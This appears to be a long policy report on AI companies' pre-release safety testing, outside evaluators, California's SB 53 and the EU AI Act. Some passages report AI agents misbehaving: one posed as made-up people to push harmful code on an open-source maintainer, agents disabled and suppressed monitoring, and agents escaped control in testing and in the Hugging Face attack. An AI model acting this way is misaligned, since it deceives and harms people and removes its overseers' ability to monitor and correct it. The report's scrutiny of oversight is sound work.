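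If outside testers get a model a month before launch, the company can fix the flaws they find before customers use it, whereas giving them access a month after launch means customers have already had those flaws for a month. Publishing a report late does less harm than testing late, since the company may have tested on time. But a company should need the test results to decide whether to launch, so it should have most of what it needs to write the report by launch day. A long delay is therefore some evidence that it hadn't finished testing by launch.

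### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul wording

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". TIME reported that by early April, Google had given all of its hundreds of millions of free users access to the model.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results at the production launch. That launch would come after a limited release to gather feedback, she said, though the release was hardly limited by the time she spoke.

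Fortune (2025) wrote on 9 April that Google had broken its White House promise to publish reports on major new models. The promise covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, but Google could hardly argue that this limit excluded a model it advertised as the leader.

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME says the card was eight pages long, with only a brief section on safety tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) gives the length as six pages and quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. In it, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

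On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the release on 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. TIME does not report when those three got access, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before the public could use it.

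| What Google promised at Seoul | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Assess risks "before deploying that model or system" | Said it had tested before release; published detailed results 34 days after |
| "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations | Published a short card after 22 days and the details after 34 |
| Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk | Mentioned unnamed testers in April; named four in August, after questions from a journalist |
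| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Gave the AI Security Institute the model after release |

Google may not have broken the literal terms of any of these promises. The Seoul text sets no deadline for the public report, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when outside tests are needed. Google's case is weakest on the third row, because "third-party external testers" gives little detail about who took part or how. On the first row, outsiders have only Google's word, though dated records of the tests would settle the matter.

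A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This is accurate only if development continued after Google had given the public access to the model, which is roughly what Google meant by calling it "experimental". Most readers would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested the model before release.

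The letter therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. It also asked Google to set a fixed timetable for safety reports and to disclose the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would require little of Google and would make the next dispute much easier to resolve.

Some people who follow these promises thought the letter put too much weight on the report's date. They argued that publishing a month late does little harm in itself, and that the delay matters mainly for what it suggests about the testing. They also pointed out that much of the danger comes from use inside the company, which starts well before public launch. Both points seem right, but outsiders can check the date and usually can't check the quality of the tests.

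### Grok 4 and other late reports

xAI took longer than Google to publish a safety report. It had promised at Seoul that its approach to safety would be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", in the words that TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, and it had published a draft safety framework in February 2025. It released Grok 4 that July without a model card. On 29 August TIME reported that xAI had still not released any safety report for the model.

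xAI did later publish a card, dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch but nine days before TIME's article. xAI may have put it online after that date, or TIME may have missed it. Either way, people were using the company's most capable model for weeks before they could read anything about how xAI had tested it.

Other companies had similar lapses that year. TIME notes that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. According to Nolan, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London. The letter is therefore poor evidence that Google was worse than its competitors.

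### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In November 2023, six months before Seoul, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. Many people believe that the companies made a stronger promise about outside testing then than they did in Seoul.

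The published statement was vaguer. It said that governments and companies both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. It did not specify which models the companies would share, how long before launch, or what would happen if a test went badly.

Later descriptions of the agreement vary. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says a number of companies agreed to open their models to the institute for pre-deployment testing. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, refers to "the testing agreement at Bletchley", but says only that the companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". A company could do that by helping to test a model after its release.

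In April 2024, Politico reported that leading companies had not given the institute access to their models before release. In its progress report a month later, the institute said it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the companies. The two accounts suggest that companies rarely gave pre-release access, which is far from what Sunak had described.

Some observers concluded that the companies had never made a clear commitment, and the published text supports that reading. No company appears to have signed a promise to hand over particular models before launch, so it is hard to say that any company broke one. But the companies don't seem to have publicly corrected Sunak. They got credit for a stronger promise than the published one, much as Anthropic later did with its pledge to pause.

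### Why testing before release is hard

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "very difficult to implement". A company that had given little access had an obvious reason to say so, but the institute's later work shows that his claim had some merit.

Thorough testing requires more access than customers get. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2025 statement that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also tried to get round early safeguards. All of this would be valuable to an attacker, so every extra person with access adds some risk. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers, but it might then be able to see the testers'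 questions, which is awkward if those questions draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

The tests themselves can also cause harm. Ticong reports that in one set of 122 runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent posed as several made-up people to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

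Time is another difficulty, partly because good tests take long to build. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it, and that the institute said it was solved "the first time we used it". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had planned to use the test for several months.

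When a model solves the hardest available test, testers learn only that its ability is at least that high, so the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". To find the upper limit, it would need a harder test, which it could not build in the few weeks before a launch. The test also had no human defenders and none of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so even this minimum was measured against a fairly easy kind of target.

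Companies and governments also want secrecy. A company may not want competitors to learn that a new model is nearly ready, and a government may not want to publicize a weakness. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received other companies' latest models before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. The minister replied in a written answer that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies may well share more if they can rely on that discretion, but the public then cannot tell a model that the institute examined and found acceptable from one it never saw.

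It is also unclear what should happen after a bad result. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so it can advise a company but can't stop a launch. OpenAI says the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The company launched the model in mid-November with stricter safeguards on risky cyber requests, and required extra security checks for wider access. The institute published its findings on 1 December. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some business networks might now be at risk and urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

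OpenAI may have responded sensibly, since the tests measured the model without its safeguards and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before launch. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute's findings led to the stricter safeguards, or whether any result would have delayed the launch. OpenAI and the institute could agree in advance which results would require a delay and who would decide when the delay ends.

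The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He is right that the institute lacks power, but its advice can still be useful. Ticong writes that earlier findings by government testers led Anthropic to change its defences. The institute could hardly have had that effect if it had received the models only after launch.

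### Which models the UK institute has tested before release

Access to new models became much more common after 2024, but it still depends on decisions that companies and governments can reverse.

| Model | Access for the UK institute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | After release | Google's statement to TIME |
| Gemini 3, late 2025 | Before release | An MP's question; the minister did not confirm it |
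| Claude Mythos and Fable, by June 2026 | Before release | UK government |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not before release | Press reports and the institute's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | UK government and the institute |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Before release | OpenAI |

Google's record improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, if the MP's question was accurate. Anthropic was cooperating closely with the institute in the first half of 2026. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of House of Lords proceedings on 16 June, the government says that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. The institute used that access to find risks in advance. In its tests, the Mythos preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding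 in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and limited access to approved American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the company had given the model to comparable American organisations but not to the UK institute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites its own source for the British exclusion. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, effectively confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

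According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be right, because Google had already done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic. Even that seems to conflict with Politico's 2024 report, unless it refers only to the period after regular testing began.

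Anthropic probably didn't break a promise here. The Seoul wording lets a company choose its outside testers, and American organisations did get the model. The UK institute could also examine Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day. Ticong reports that it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted researchers, so testing Fable 5.1 would be a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1.

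American government testers can't easily replace the British ones either. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as updated 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the government centre that does the testing receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. So even if the centre tested Mythos 5.1 thoroughly, the public may never learn what it found.

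### Whether the US government was behind the decision

Some British officials suspected from the start that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at the request of the US administration. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times report in Russian, notes that nobody had confirmed this. The suspicion became more plausible two weeks later, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them.

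A British official confirmed to Bloomberg the next day that Politico's report was accurate (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Bloomberg.

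The request is therefore fairly well established, but its connection to Mythos 5.1 is unconfirmed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold the model, but gives no source. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave the UK institute no explanation.

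Circumstantial evidence points towards American pressure. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to partners at home and abroad. In June the government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order from around the same time that set up a voluntary preview of the most capable models for the US government, before any other trusted partner.

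GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, because the UK institute tested it before its release in early September, within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch. If the White House applied its policy to every new frontier model, either American testers had already finished testing Astra or the two companies treated the request differently. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons, since it intended Mythos 5.1 for sensitive work in biology and cybersecurity. The request probably played some part, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

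On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit describes this as a reversal of the American policy. He said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the arrangement was still working in November.

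### Evaluators inside the companies

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 was about sending a model to testers, but a company can also bring testers in. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding evaluators at the company would reduce several problems with pre-release testing. The model stays on the company's own systems, which lowers the risk of theft. Evaluators can start while the model is still in training rather than when it is nearly finished. They can also see how employees use it before release, which is when some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened. If they can read internal test results, they may notice a worrying one that the company left out of its system card.

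The best-documented step so far is the placement of six Apollo Research staff at OpenAI. OpenAI released or documented five models between early September and mid-November, and six people can't examine every one closely. The six are also there to study covert misbehaviour by models, so nobody from Apollo would be looking at biological weapons. There is less public detail on how Anthropic has carried out its own pledge.

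The terms of access matter more than the number of evaluators. The Associated Press reports that companies can limit what evaluators see and can do without their evaluations. An evaluation group that depends on a company for access, and perhaps for income, has a reason to soften its criticism to be invited back. The evaluators may be entirely honest, but readers of their report cannot tell how much concern about losing access affected it.

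A company could deal with much of this by fixing the length of the placement in advance, letting the evaluators choose their own tests, and giving them direct access to its board. It could still remove details that would help an attacker, as long as the evaluators could say how much it had removed.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies choose their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't depend on AI companies for business. Embedded evaluators know more about how a model was trained and how employees use it. The two groups could check each other's work if companies let them compare results.

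The September pledges will be easier to judge once the first evaluators report. The most informative detail may be whether they can publish, without the company's approval, a list of what they asked to see and what the company refused.

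## When the promise is backed by law

Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw their offers to embed outside evaluators whenever they like, but they have less freedom over their safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI company to violate its own framework.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total.

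Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, security and internal deployment. The state doesn't set the thresholds or tests, so a fairly weak framework could be legal if it covered all ten subjects and the company followed it.

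The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a model helped a thousand criminals do $2 million of damage each in separate attacks, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

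| When | What a large company must do |
|---|---|
| Before or at a model's release | Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the same office |
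| Within 30 days of a material change to its framework | Publish the new text and a justification |

SB 53's requirement for a release report would have settled some earlier disputes. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. The law has no exception for experimental products. It does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google could hardly have used that exemption for a model open to the general public. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would have become a factual question about computing power.

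The rules on internal use are weaker. A company has to send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but mostly on its own schedule, and California's public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries. The 30-day rule also leaves a gap, because a company could loosen its framework on Monday, release M under the looser version on Tuesday and publish the change a month later. An attentive reader might notice sooner, since the report released with M has to summarise what the company did under its framework.

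SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack happened "without triggering any disclosure rule".

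Employees may be the best source of information for enforcing SB 53, since most of what outsiders know about rushed testing came from leaks. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law and tell the attorney general. It must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections don't cover a product engineer who sees the safety team overruled on a launch date, though California's general whistleblower law may help.

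Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, as well as for failing to file reports or making false statements. The law doesn't give the state the power to stop a release.

### Two allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the campaign group that graded companies' Seoul frameworks, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, though neither accusation was a court case. Nolan (2026) reported the February accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, and Forlini (2026) covered the September one in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

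| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's rule | Preparedness Framework: safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity risk | Frontier Governance Framework: estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes assessment details at launch |
| What OpenAI did | Rated the model High in cybersecurity and released it, apparently without those safeguards | Released all three without publishing risk tiers |
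| OpenAI's reply | The rule is ambiguous, and applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy | It is "confident" that it complies |

OpenAI did add some safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed full access for software developers and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. These measures protect against misuse by customers, but The Midas Project was concerned that the model itself might deceive OpenAI, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research.

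OpenAI replied that these extra safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. This makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its task is less likely to carry out a plan against its developer. But OpenAI put the clarification in the system card it released with the model, so outsiders couldn't challenge it before the launch.

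OpenAI's reading also depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy, an ability for which the company has said it has no definitive test. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

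OpenAI later wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have favoured adding the safeguards.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's rule originally meant, before the system card clarified it. If the card changed the rule, OpenAI should probably have published a revised framework with a justification. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said he didn't find the original text ambiguous. The allegation is credible but unproven, and OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the rule before the launch.

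The Hugging Face attack revived the argument in July. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who both thought a model involved had apparently reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. The attack involved much newer models, so it is weak evidence of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone in February.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, naming it as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. According to Forlini, OpenAI's system cards for the three later releases didn't mention a tier for any of these risks.

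The framework's wording is looser than the allegation suggests. OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but didn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. It hadn't defined numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, because it considered its approach "exploratory".

Readers probably lose little information from the missing tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, because OpenAI already rates models for both on a similar scale under its Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 for weapons uses the same phrase as the High threshold for biology, "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, which is close to OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical could make a good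 guess at its tier.

For loss of control, however, readers have no other rating to use because, as the Midas Project notes, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. But OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it made such an assessment for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results by launch. Otherwise, it should explain why an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable for a model released less than two months after its agents had broken into another company.

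OpenAI's best defence may be that SB 53 requires only summaries and doesn't prescribe a format. The company could argue that it gave its summary in the Astra system card, where it reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions, such as circumventing controls. But a comparison with an older model doesn't show whether Astra can reliably evade monitoring, which is part of the definition of Tier 2 for loss of control.

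OpenAI instead told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices align with the law. This leaves some doubt about which promises are legally binding. The instruction to stop development at the Critical threshold is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says sometimes goes "beyond current legal requirements". A company could keep its legal framework general and put its most specific promises in another document, where the attorney general might find them harder to enforce.

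A court might not accept that separation, because OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together" describe its practices. And SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then demanded more information from OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

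He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, because the company knew its models were dangerous but tested them in an insecure environment and supervised them poorly. There is no public sign so far of a penalty under SB 53 for either of the Midas Project's allegations.

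According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, the Hugging Face attack was part of a much larger problem than the public knew. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been minor. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also accused OpenAI of not answering its detailed questions.

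OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The older laws may suit this case better. SB 53 provides for a fine, while the lawsuit also seeks a court order to change OpenAI's practices, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The older laws also don't require the state to prove that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

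If the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety, the consequences could reach beyond SB 53. A company that publicly promises to test its models and doesn't might face a penalty for deceiving people, even if the promise was voluntary.

A separate incident shows how little outsiders can learn about compliance with SB 53. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception and the catastrophic risk had materially increased, this sounds closer to SB 53's fourth kind of critical incident than the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI may have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services on time, but those reports are confidential. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

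### What the European Union requires before release

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than SB 53 does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The company must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

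These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. This later deadline applies to the most disputed releases of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

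To sell M in Europe, a company that signed the code must first identify M's systemic risks, including the four that OpenAI covers in its Frontier Governance Framework. It then tests M and compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance, usually as measurable tiers. It can go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless M is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

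By the time M goes on sale, the company must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the tests and justifies the release. The code sometimes lets the company send an interim report first and the full version a few weeks later. This duty is stricter than SB 53's because a regulator sees the reasoning as well as a summary of the results. The public may see much less than the regulator does. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI uses for the EU code, so the AI Office may already have the loss-of-control assessment that the Midas Project couldn't find.

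The code also limits how weak a company's framework can be. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code, as METR quotes it, defines as going "beyond best practice". If a company uses tiers, it must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's cybersecurity scale stops at Tier 3, which Astra seems to have reached, so the company may need to add a fourth.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers could affect a launch much more than a fine from California. It is too early to judge the Commission by its fines, because it must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing one.

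### How large the penalties are

Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure. At that rate, the company would take in about $133,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time for OpenAI to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| California's unfair-competition law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | About one second |
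| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days ($2.1 billion) |

SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. For the September allegation, a court could count three violations, one for each release, or twelve, one for each risk category in each release. At the maximum penalty of $1 million each, twelve violations would come to $12 million, equal to 90 minutes of the company's revenue.

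The number of violations matters even more in Bonta's lawsuit. It would take 400 penalties of $2,500 to equal one maximum fine under SB 53, and 840,000 to equal $2.1 billion. If the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, the total could still be very large. Xinhua reports that the lawsuit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which could double the number of penalties.

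The European figure is a maximum, and it is probably too high for OpenAI because the Commission would use turnover from the previous financial year, which can be far below current revenue at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's turnover that year was a third of the current rate, the maximum fine would be $700 million.

In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to assess M, the assessment was worthwhile only if expected penalties exceeded $45 million. One SB 53 fine couldn't reach that threshold even if the company were certain to get caught. A $2.1 billion EU fine would exceed it if the chance of being fined were just over 2%. Fines are usually below the maximum, but a modest risk of EU enforcement could still change the company's decision.

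The comparison leaves out other consequences of breaking the law. An investigation can expose internal documents, take up executives' time and worry investors and customers. A $1 million fine would also hurt a company with revenue just above $500 million more than it would hurt OpenAI. These consequences give SB 53 more force than its fines suggest, but only if companies expect the attorney general to enforce it.

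### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Suppose two companies are subject to SB 53. One promises that outsiders will test every new model for 20 working days before release, and the other promises outside testing "where appropriate". Both then launch a model after 15 days of outside testing. The first has violated its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied, even though the two models were equally well tested.

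A lawyer for the first company might reasonably advise it to adopt the second company's wording. Some of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reads as if OpenAI had followed similar advice. Under the framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts, uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and may conduct lighter tests "from time to time". OpenAI had used flexible language before SB 53 took effect, so these phrases don't prove that the law made the wording vaguer.

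SB 53 provides some protection against empty frameworks. A company has to cover all ten subjects, and if it materially weakens a rule, it must publish the new version and a justification. Its release reports must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a company that promised outside testing "where appropriate" but never did any would have to disclose that at every launch. Customers, journalists and researchers could then compare it with its competitors.

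Small fines also mean companies have less to gain from making their promises vague. Rewriting a framework to avoid a possible $1 million penalty would make little financial sense if customers or employees valued the original promise. Raising the fines would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

A legislature could avoid some of this problem by requiring every framework to state at least how long testing will take, which results would delay a launch and who can stop one. It could leave the choice of tests to companies, because a test written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. A requirement to name the person who can stop a launch wouldn't become outdated as models improved.

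Until then, SB 53 probably does more to make companies honest about their assessments than to improve the assessments. That is an improvement on the voluntary commitments, under which outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had tested a model at all. Johnston, who has accused OpenAI of breaking the law twice, told Nolan that it sets a very low floor, requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary.

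### Other state laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 would add outside audits from 2028. An auditor could look at internal records the public never sees, and might have quickly settled the question of Astra's missing loss-of-control tier. But if the audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will still pass easily.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its transparency framework is similar to SB 53's, so large companies should be able to use much of the same work for both. OpenAI's head of global affairs welcomed the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

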